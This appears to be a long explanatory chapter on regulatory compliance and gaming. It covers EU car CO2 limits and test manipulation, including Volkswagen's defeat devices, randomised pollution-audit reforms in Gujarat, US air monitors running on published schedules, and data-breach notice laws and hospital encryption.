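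## Car emissions: from a voluntary target to binding limits and test gaming

Unlike the US accident rules, which never limited how many accidents a plant could have, European law limits car emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit replaced a voluntary target for the same pollutant, measured by the same laboratory test. Drivers' fuel records show what the cars emitted on the road, so outsiders can track both official compliance and actual emissions.

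The pollutant is carbon dioxide. No filter removes it from the exhaust, so a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns. Anyone with a car's fuel receipts and odometer readings can work out its emissions per kilometre.

### A target the industry set for itself

In March 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, agreed with the European Commission to reduce the average emissions of its members' new cars. The average was to fall by a quarter, from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008, according to DieselNet's *EU*, an online guide to emission rules. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar agreements, and the companies involved sold about 90 percent of new cars in the EU. Each association had to reach its target collectively. Individual companies had no targets of their own, and there was no fine if an association missed its target.

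The campaign group Transport & Environment says in *European Parliament and Member States Reach Agreement on Cars and CO2* (2008) that the industry made this commitment after lobbying aggressively against legislation. That fits Maxwell and colleagues' theory, in which firms make a smaller cut to avoid a strict law. The commitment also had the weakness that Segerson and Miceli identified, since every carmaker could hope that the others would make the reductions.

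By 2007 the average was 158 grams, according to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. In the target year it was 154 grams, so the industry missed its target by 14 grams and made about 70 percent of the promised cut.

New cars improved much less on the road than in official tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official figures with fuel records that German drivers log on a website. By that estimate, new cars emitted 182 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 and 180 in 2007, while the official average fell from 170 to 159. Some of the difference may come from air conditioning, which spread to nearly all new cars and is switched off during the test. Still, most of the official reduction in those six years of voluntary effort did not occur on the road.

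### A limit with fines

The Commission announced a binding limit in 2007, and it became law in April 2009. Each manufacturer's new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre. The limit covered 65 percent of a manufacturer's cars in 2012, 75 percent in 2013, 80 percent in 2014 and all of them from 2015. A limit of 95 grams followed from 2020.

The fine was €5 per car for the first gram over the limit and rose to €95 for each gram from the fourth on. A maker whose fleet matched the 2007 average of 146 grams, on the law's measure, would have paid €1,280 per car, compared with an average car price of €22,250.

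The limit also depended on weight. In grams per kilometre, a manufacturer could emit

130 + 0.046 × (average weight of its cars in kilograms − 1,370).

The limit was about 124 grams of CO2 per kilometre for a firm whose cars averaged 1,250 kilograms and 143 grams for one whose cars averaged 1,650. Governments fought over this formula because each wanted the version that suited its own carmakers. Germany, whose firms make heavy cars, wanted a steeper allowance for weight, and France and Italy wanted none.

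The industry average reached 127 grams in 2013, two years early. By the official figures alone, the law had made carmakers do more than it required. The table compares those figures with estimates from German drivers. Its last column comes from *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), which used 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers of company cars in the Netherlands. That study groups cars by the year the model came out, so changes in the gap between official and on-road figures show up sooner.

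| Year | Official average (g/km) | On-road estimate (g/km) | Gap | Gap for newly released models, Dutch company cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% | 14% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% | 19% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% | 21% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% | 30% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% | 34% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% | 35% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% | 47% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% | 53% |
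| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% | 54% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% | – |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% | – |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% | – |

The binding limit coincided with a faster fall in on-road emissions, which dropped by about 1.7 grams a year from 2007 to 2017, compared with 0.3 grams a year from 2001 to 2007. But over the ten years to 2017, the official average fell by 40 grams and the on-road estimate by only 17. The law can't be credited with all of that 17-gram fall, because oil prices reached a record in 2008 and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. Those taxes also gave carmakers a reason to beat the limit early, since a lower rating made a car cheaper to own.

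After carmakers met the 2015 limit, the official average barely fell, from 120 grams in 2015 to 119 in 2017. Tietge and colleagues list the lack of an imminent deadline among the likely reasons. When the next limit arrived in 2020, fully electric cars rose from 2 to 6 percent of registrations in a single year, according to Transport & Environment (2021). Carmakers were evidently able to sell far cleaner cars but mostly waited until a deadline required it.

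### How carmakers met the limit

A carmaker could lower its average emissions by changing prices to sell more of its low-emission cars, designing smaller cars, fitting better technology, or improving only its test results. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, distinguished between these methods using data on cars sold in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011.

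Official emissions fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011. The average car became 1 percent heavier and 3 percent more powerful, so buyers had not moved to smaller cars. The share of diesels did not change. Reynaert concluded that changes in the mix of cars sold explain none of the fall.

The whole fall therefore came from lower ratings for cars of a given size and power. After the announcement, these ratings improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, while on-road emissions improved only about 0.7 points a year faster. So roughly 30 percent of the extra improvement came from real technology and roughly 70 percent from gaming. The split is approximate because Reynaert had on-road figures for only about a quarter of the cars. Reynaert and Sallee, with data up to 2014, put gaming's share at around 65 percent.

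To separate the law's effect from those of taxes and the recession, Reynaert simulated the car market with and without the law. The law cut real emissions by about 5 percent, against a target of 18 percent. With strict enforcement and no gaming, the cut would have been about 13 percent.

The weight formula also reduced the effect. Many small cars fall below a flat limit, so a firm can comply partly by selling more of them. The formula set a tighter limit for light cars, which left few models below it and pushed firms to improve ratings instead. In the simulation, a flat limit cut real emissions by nearly 12 percent even with the same rate of gaming, but at a much higher cost to buyers.

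### Legal ways to pass the test

The test dated from the 1990s. A professional driver took one car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers, with the air conditioning off, while instruments measured the exhaust. The rollers had to resist the wheels as much as air and road would, so technicians first let the car coast to a stop on a track and measured how quickly it slowed.

Carmakers could prepare the car for both stages. According to Reynaert and Sallee, they removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. A car that coasts further gets a lower resistance setting on the rollers, so it burns less fuel there. Independent testers measured higher resistance than manufacturers had declared, and one study cited by Tietge and colleagues attributes more than a third of the gap to this difference alone.

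Engineers could also tune an engine for the exact speeds in the test, or choose technology that works best under test conditions. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway.

European law did not expressly forbid most of this preparation. The laboratories also depended on carmakers for payment, much as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat depended on the factories they audited. Reynaert cites a European Parliament report that blamed national governments for underfunding test facilities and found that France, Germany and Italy had evidence of the problem but did not act on it. Car factories are large employers in all three countries, and their governments had a domestic industry to protect, as bank supervisors did in the 2011 capital exercise.

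### Volkswagen's illegal software

Volkswagen broke the law outright, over a different pollutant. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog. The equipment that removes them uses extra fuel or a fluid that the owner has to refill. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected laboratory tests from the steering position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls in full during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit.

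Engineers at West Virginia University discovered this by testing three diesels on American roads with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that publishes the *From Laboratory to Road* reports, had commissioned the tests. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

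The EPA and California's air pollution regulator, the California Air Resources Board, then investigated. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, but the updated cars still exceeded the limit. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the US, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and on environmental projects. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and accepted $4.3 billion in penalties. The total cost passed €30 billion, or about €2,700 per affected car.

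Carmakers faced no comparable penalty for legally gaming the carbon dioxide test, although it misled the same buyers and regulators. Reynaert infers from carmakers' behaviour that they did not expect lawsuits and reputational damage to cost more than cleaner engines.

### Who gains when everyone games the test

Car buyers can gain from test gaming even if it fools them. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule requiring a 5 percent cut in average fuel consumption, which every firm met only on paper. Buyers who trusted the ratings sometimes chose the wrong car, which cost them about €17 per household. But they gained about €232 per household because carmakers no longer had to raise the prices of less efficient cars to steer buyers to other models. Without any rule, the same gaming cost buyers €24, because firms charged more for cars that looked efficient.

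The result depends on how firms would otherwise have complied. If honest compliance means fitting technology that saves drivers more than it costs, gaming leaves buyers €375 worse off. Tietge and colleagues also estimate that the gap costs the average customer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel, much of which the €17 leaves out. Reynaert and Sallee count only the harm from choosing a different car because of a false rating, since a driver who would have bought the same car with an accurate rating would have paid for that fuel too.

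The public loses more clearly. In the simulation, average emissions per car were about 6 percent higher than under honest compliance, and more people bought cars. Governments that tax cars by their official ratings also lost about €10 billion in revenue across 11 countries in 2016, according to a study that Tietge and colleagues cite.

Honest carmakers also lost in the simulation. A firm that complied honestly while all its rivals gamed the test lost 16 percent of its profit. It would have lost 10 percent even without the rule, because buyers compare ratings. A firm that gamed the test while its rivals were honest gained 38 percent with the rule and 20 percent without it. The rule therefore increased the reward for undercutting careful firms, which a uniform mandate should protect.

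The industry as a whole stood to lose less. Reynaert estimates that the limit cost carmakers about €0.6 billion in profit for each year's cars, and would have cost about €0.95 billion without gaming. The margins of error are wide and the two studies use different simulations, but together they suggest that an honest firm stood to lose more from its rivals' gaming than from the cost of cleaner engines. A carmaker could sincerely say that it would pay for real cuts if its rivals did, and still game the test because it knew they would game it too.

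### A better test and a new gap

From 2017 the EU replaced the old test with a longer and more realistic one, WLTP, and began to test nitrogen oxide emissions on the road. The new test removed most of the gap between official and on-road carbon dioxide emissions, but carmakers then began to widen it again. The gap was about 8 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2022, as Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported from ICCT research. Over those four years, official emissions fell by 7.3 percent and on-road emissions by 2.3 percent.

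Since 2021 new cars have also carried monitors that record their fuel use. Their data show a much larger gap between real and official emissions for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or an engine. Transport & Environment's analysis of data from 220,000 cars found that hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars averaged 169. The hybrids' real emissions had risen from 138 grams the year before, while their official rating had fallen from 28.

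Plug-in hybrids can emit more than their official ratings because the ratings rely on an assumption about how far people drive on electricity. Suppose a hybrid emits 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre when its engine is running. If regulators assume that drivers cover 85 percent of the distance on electricity, its rating is 24 grams. If drivers really cover 25 percent, it emits 120 grams. A carmaker can benefit from this gap without manipulating the test, by selling hybrids to people who seldom plug them in. It has little reason to care whether buyers charge their cars, because each car still counts as 24 grams towards its limit.

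The EU began to correct the assumption in 2025 and plans a second correction for 2027, which carmakers want cancelled. Regulators now have the on-road figures they lacked under the old test, but fines still depend on the official rating.

In 2025 the EU let carmakers meet that year's tighter limit as an average over 2025 to 2027, which gave firms that were behind two more years to catch up. That December the Commission proposed lowering the emissions cut required by 2035 from 100 to 90 percent, so that carmakers could go on selling some cars with combustion engines.

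On 4 November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a 2035 car CO2 reduction target of 87.5 percent, with credits for using low-carbon European steel (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). The full Parliament is due to vote in December and must then negotiate with national governments (财联社, *欧洲议会拟放宽2035年汽车减排目标 燃油车禁售政策进一步松动*, 2026). An industry paper that leaked in April proposed 80 percent.

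The carmakers have a case for weaker limits, since electric cars have sold more slowly than lawmakers expected and energy in Europe is expensive. But their rivals in the European market, including importers, face the same limits. If unequal rules were the main obstacle, carmakers would have little reason to ask for weaker limits for everyone.

### Stricter than Washington wanted

Some of the same companies took the opposite course in the US. In 2018 the federal government proposed to freeze emission standards for new cars at their 2020 level, instead of the cuts of nearly 5 percent a year that the existing rule required until 2025. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the California Air Resources Board to cut emissions from cars sold nationwide by 3.7 percent a year from the 2022 to the 2026 models. Volvo joined later. The final federal rule, issued in 2020, required cuts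 of 1.5 percent a year.

These firms seemed willing to accept a cost that most of their competitors did not have to bear, but they also had to consider state law. California had long had special permission to set its own car standards, and the states that followed it made up about a third of the US market. The federal government was trying to withdraw that permission, and nobody knew how the courts would rule or who would win the 2020 election. The agreement spared the firms the risk of having to build different cars for different states, and its terms were less strict than those of the rule the government was scrapping.

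General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead backed the federal government in court against California. General Motors withdrew its support within weeks of the November 2020 election, and the other two followed early in 2021. The cost of cleaner cars had not changed in the meantime, so the companies seem to have based their position on the law they expected.

The agreement also led the US Justice Department to open an antitrust inquiry into the four carmakers in August 2019. Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can break the law even if their purpose is cleaner air, a worry that AI developers now share. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. One of its lawyers later told Congress that department leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the agreement on Twitter, though the department's ethics office judged the inquiry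 reasonable. A carmaker doesn't risk an antitrust case by obeying a federal standard, so firms that want to do more together have another reason to ask for a law.

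## Industrial pollution audits in Gujarat: who pays the auditor

All the laboratories that tested cars depended on payment from carmakers, so the car data can't show how much that payment mattered. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator to change who paid factories' auditors and how factories hired them, without changing the pollution limits.

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants in certain polluting categories, defined by their products and waste water, had to submit an audit each year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. The board had to recertify audit teams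 every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

The plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, put the cost of a proper audit at about 40,000 rupees ($800) for a textile factory, the most common type of plant in their sample. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The state pollution board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board was ignoring them.

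### The new terms

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, picked at random, had their audits on new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
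- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

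### Readings just under the limit

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as meeting it, but the rechecks found 59 percent of plants above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
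|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New terms | 39% | 14% |

If the cluster came from plants aiming just under the limit to spend as little as possible on cleaning their emissions, the rechecks would have shown it too. The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, presumably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure near the limit than to measure a low one.

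Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but some false reporting continued, as the 39 percent in the table shows.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. This suggests that better auditors signing up for the better-paid work does not fully explain the difference.

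The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

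### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. At plants that discharged their water without further treatment, organic waste in the water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit of 30.

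The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, gives a 28 percent fall for air and water pollutants combined, which is easy to misread as a fall in both.

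The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The cuts in pollution came from plants far above the limit, because a truthful report was likely to bring severe penalties only for them. Plants less than 50 percent over the limit got a closure warning or lost their utilities in under a tenth of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

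Both groups of plants had the same limits and the same regulator, so the difference in pollution between them measures what verification added to the existing rule. The audited plants cut pollution even though similar plants in the same cities, presumably including some of their competitors, stayed under the old system. Verification led some plants to exceed the limits by less, but nothing in the results suggests over-compliance.

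Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Random assignment without the common fund

In 2015, Gujarat changed its system so that software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that the audited firm doesn't pay its auditor directly.

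Random assignment may not keep auditors independent, even when the audited party pays nothing for the audit. China assigned outside companies to run the air monitors in its cities, and the assignments were unrelated to a city's economy or pollution. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, found that cities then gave other contracts to the companies that ran their monitors. This happened where officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older. Plants in Gujarat could in principle have given their auditors other paid work too.

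### More inspections, and who chose them

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors, and the same researchers tested whether more visits would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covered 960 plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. Recently retired board staff helped carry them out, and the number of visits rose from about two a year to four, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the work. The researchers spread the extra visits at random across the 481 plants, so the inspectors could not choose where to make them.

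The visits barely reduced total pollution, although plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it. The board required plants to install pollution controls, and nearly all of them had done so. The controls worked well when they were running, but many plants didn't run them because of the cost. An inspector who checked only for equipment would have found that most plants had made the required investment.

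*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, attributes the weak effect of extra inspections to where the inspectors went. The board punished only extreme polluters, so a typical plant had little to fear from more visits, however many. The extra visits found many more plants slightly over the limit but no more at five or ten times the limit, because inspectors had already found those on visits they chose themselves. When inspectors used their own judgement, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year.

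Duflo and colleagues used the results to simulate other ways of allocating visits. In their model, inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The inspectors evidently had useful knowledge that random selection doesn't use, even though the study also found their information about pollution to be poor. Discretion still carries a risk, because an inspector could use it to avoid a friend's factory.

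Assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from picking lenient ones and changed nothing else, since every plant was already due an audit. Choosing plants for inspection at random did not help because it kept the regulator from using what it knew about where to look. California's random workplace inspections did reduce injuries, but in Gujarat even the comparison plants already had about two visits a year.

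Better information doesn't help much if the penalty is wrong. The researchers compare Gujarat's system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. A later trial in Surat involved 344 factories with devices that sent the pollution board live readings of their particle emissions. Half, chosen at random, joined a market for pollution permits. According to J-PAL, they emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, which had the same devices but stayed under the old limits and penalties.

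### An honest reading on a chosen day

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could also have run its pollution controls just for that day and produced a low but accurate reading. Making auditors independent does not prevent this. The clearest evidence of this kind of gaming comes from US air monitors, which took genuine readings on a publicly known schedule.

The EPA sets national limits for fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed them face costly restrictions on industry and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. The EPA therefore let many sites run every sixth day, and published the dates a year ahead.

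In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six, the air was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Few things in nature or business follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain by anything but the monitoring schedule. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a site closed. After a closure, pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run, which suggests that someone had been reducing pollution on those days rather than moving it to others.

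The gap averaged only 1.6 percent, but it was over 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had been clean. Suppose the limit is 15 and a county's air is at 15.5 on unmonitored days and 7 percent lower, at 14.4, on monitored days. The true average is 15.3, above the limit, but the official average is 14.4.

Factories could hardly have organised this among themselves, and unlike local governments, they don't usually see last month's readings. Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitor was running. That difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't be the whole mechanism. Gaps also tended to be large in counties with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity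 and can probably shift production between days.

A later study by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, only partly supports Zou's findings. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 2014 to 2020 and used a different estimate of pollution. For monitors that ran every third day, it found air about 9 percent dirtier on off-days, whereas Zou had found almost no gap. Its result for monitors that ran every sixth day was inconclusive. Air was also about 4 percent dirtier when daily monitors were off. Daily monitors have no published days off, so a factory can't plan around them, but a local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. The evaluation found no proof of deliberate manipulation at any site.

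The EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule and to share it only with the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors, and their laboratories, which should make it harder for factories to time their emissions. But Zou's evidence points mainly to local governments, and they will still have the dates. Running monitors continuously would remove the off-days, and the share of sites on intermittent schedules had already fallen from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. Even then, a company that can see the readings could adjust its emissions in response. The watchdog describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes and, according to a news report, allegedly used them in this way. Oklahoma, where the company had another plant, cut off its access after a similar allegation reached the state.

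## Data protection: breach notices, hospital security spending and the GDPR

When a firm loses customers' data, it may be the only one that knows, whereas researchers can measure a factory's pollution without the owner's help. In July 2003 California began requiring firms to tell people when an unauthorised person had obtained their personal information. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had similar laws. These breach-notice laws did not require any particular security measure, so anything a firm spent on prevention in response would be more than the law required. Legislators hoped that the cost and embarrassment of writing to customers would persuade firms to protect data better.

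Each state's law protected that state's residents, wherever the firm was based, so an Oregon retailer that lost data on Californians had to notify them under California's law. Firms that sold across the country therefore soon faced much the same duty as their rivals, although the details varied. Some states required a notice whenever an outsider had probably obtained the data, and others required one only if the loss was likely to cause harm. The largest possible penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

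### A small, short-lived fall in identity theft

Breach disclosure laws make firms disclose more breaches, so the number disclosed can't show whether the laws worked. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) instead counted identity thefts, using complaints that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not, and estimated that a law cut identity theft by 6.1 percent. Another version of the paper puts the fall at 5.7 percent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8.

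This comparison would be misleading if states had passed the laws in response to rising identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues found no link between a state's rate of identity theft and how early or how fast it passed a law. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, said it passed because of a string of accidents, including a spelling error and an unrelated concern about digital signatures.

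Romanosky and colleagues describe their result as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but their figures count complaints from every cause, including stolen wallets. If breaches cause 30 percent of identity thefts, near the high end of the estimates they cite, a 5.7 percent fall in the total means a 19 percent fall in thefts caused by breaches. That would be a large effect for notification letters that many people ignored. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than one in ten of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

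The timing of the fall in identity theft suggests that better security at firms was not the main cause. It was about 3 percent lower a year after a law took effect, but the difference was no longer statistically significant six months later. If firms had invested in security, the effect should have lasted, or grown as they replaced old systems. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that the first notices made customers more careful for a while. They also found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. They had no data on what firms spent on security, so they could not test directly whether the laws raised investment.

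Firms may have had too little reason to invest in security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says that breach-notice laws are supposed to move firms mainly through fear for their reputation and sales, and also through fear of lawsuits. It concludes that the evidence is far from settled. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that a firm's share price fell briefly, by 0.6 percent on the day it disclosed a breach. The retailer TJ Maxx put the cost of a breach involving more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, yet a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

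Disclosure has worked better for restaurants. When they had to display hygiene grades, their inspection scores rose and fewer people got food poisoning. Diners can compare the grades of nearby restaurants. Customers learn from a breach notice that one firm has failed, but not whether its competitors are any safer, so a careful firm still can't show that it is careful.

### An exemption for encrypted data

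The notice laws also let firms avoid sending notices by encrypting their data, even if they lost just as much of it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. By the end of 2008, 26 states excused a firm from telling customers about a loss of encrypted data even if the key was lost too. Ten more excused the firm only if the key was safe. The security software industry had lobbied for broad exemptions, arguing that encrypted data is useless to a thief.

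Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption, and a volunteer group collected reports of data losses from the news and from state records. Encryption spread faster in states with the blanket exemption:

| | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law | Rise (from unrounded figures) |
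|---|---|---|---|
| **Blanket exemption** | 38% | 52% | 13 points |
| **No blanket exemption** | 50% | 54% | 4 points |

Hospitals in the first group of states started well behind, so part of their rise may be catching up. After allowing for differences between hospitals, states and years, Miller and Tucker estimated that the exemption made a hospital 11 percentage points more likely to use encryption. They also found that in states whose notice laws did not cover hospitals, where the exemption gave hospitals no benefit, encryption rose by about the same amount with or without it.

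Publicised losses of data did not fall. The average hospital had a 1.9 percent chance of one in any year, and the chance was 0.4 percentage points higher at hospitals that used encryption than at similar ones that didn't. Hospitals with more valuable data might both encrypt more and lose more, which would explain the difference. Miller and Tucker therefore isolated the encryption that the exemption had prompted, assuming that an exemption affects losses only by leading hospitals to encrypt. The estimated increase rose to 1.5 percentage points.

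Only about 2 percent of the medical losses involved hackers. The rest involved lost or stolen equipment, or fraud, often by staff. Encryption does not stop an employee who is entitled to read the records from selling them, and it fails if the key is kept with the data. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop with records on 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse at Troy Beaumont Hospital in Detroit. The nurse had kept the username and password for the encryption with the computer.

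The increase at encrypting hospitals came from lost equipment and fraud. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is encrypted, and that managers may become lax about who can open the files. They compare this to the theory that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. They also think that a hospital that encrypts to earn a legal exemption may do it less thoroughly than one that encrypts to protect patients.

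The exemption rewarded encryption, the one precaution a lawyer could easily confirm. Under a blanket exemption, a hospital with a weak cipher and badly kept passwords got the same relief as one that controlled its keys strictly. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the exemption could have drawn effort away from training and access controls, but Miller and Tucker had no data on those precautions and could not test this.

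Their study also measures losses, not harm. Losing a laptop that nobody can read may hurt no one, so patients could have been safer even though hospitals lost as much equipment as before. The volunteers' list also covered only losses that became public. Congress and regulators have since extended the same incentive nationwide. According to The Health Law Firm's *Failing to Encrypt Data*, health providers have had to report only losses of unsecured patient information since 2009, and encryption is one of two approved ways to secure it.

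### Security bought before a breach and after one

Hospitals also provide the closest comparison between voluntary safety spending and spending under outside pressure. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, distinguished security that an organisation bought before suffering a breach (proactive) from security it bought afterwards (reactive). According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the sample was 2,386 US healthcare organisations, with data from 2005 to 2009.

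Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes an organisation's chance of a breach at a given moment if it hasn't had one so far. Proactive security spending was associated with fewer breaches. The association was weaker in states with a breach-notice law, their measure of outside pressure. They conclude that voluntary spending achieves more than involuntary spending.

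In an appendix, Kwon and Johnson repeat the analysis using the estimated cost of each hospital's security software. Without a notice law, each extra unit of proactive spending lowered the breach rate by about 4 percent. With a law, it lowered the rate by only about 0.9 percent (the sum of the coefficients −0.041 and +0.032). Reactive spending had no significant effect in either case. The estimate of how much the law weakened the effect of proactive spending is only about 1.9 times its standard error, so its statistical significance is borderline.

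Another result in the same table points the other way. For an organisation with no security spending, a notice law was associated with a 79 percent lower breach rate, and this difference shrank as proactive spending rose. A mandate that mainly improved hospitals that had spent little would produce the same pattern, because those that had already spent heavily would have less left to fix. However, Miller and Tucker found that notice laws had no significant effect on publicised losses at hospitals over nearly the same years, so the 79 percent figure is hard to take at face value.

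Kwon and Johnson's evidence on crowding out has three other weaknesses:

- A breach-notice law doesn't compel a hospital to buy anything. A hospital in a state with a law may have bought its firewall for its own reasons, so the comparison is between states with and without a law, not between willing and unwilling spending.
- Kwon and Johnson measured how much good each unit of spending did, not whether hospitals cut their voluntary spending. A hospital could spend just as much as before and get less for it.
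- Only organisations that have had a breach can spend in reaction to one. Some of them probably had weaker security to begin with, though Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for the fact that hospitals choose when to invest.

Their explanation is still plausible. A hospital that chooses its own precautions has to think about who might attack it and how, while one worried about a rule may start from the rule's wording. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) reports a related result from 243 hospitals. At those with well-established security operations, how compliant a hospital believed it was had no effect on its actual security.

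Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which the US government paid them for. They found no link between attesting and breaches by malicious insiders, the kind of loss that encryption had also failed to prevent.

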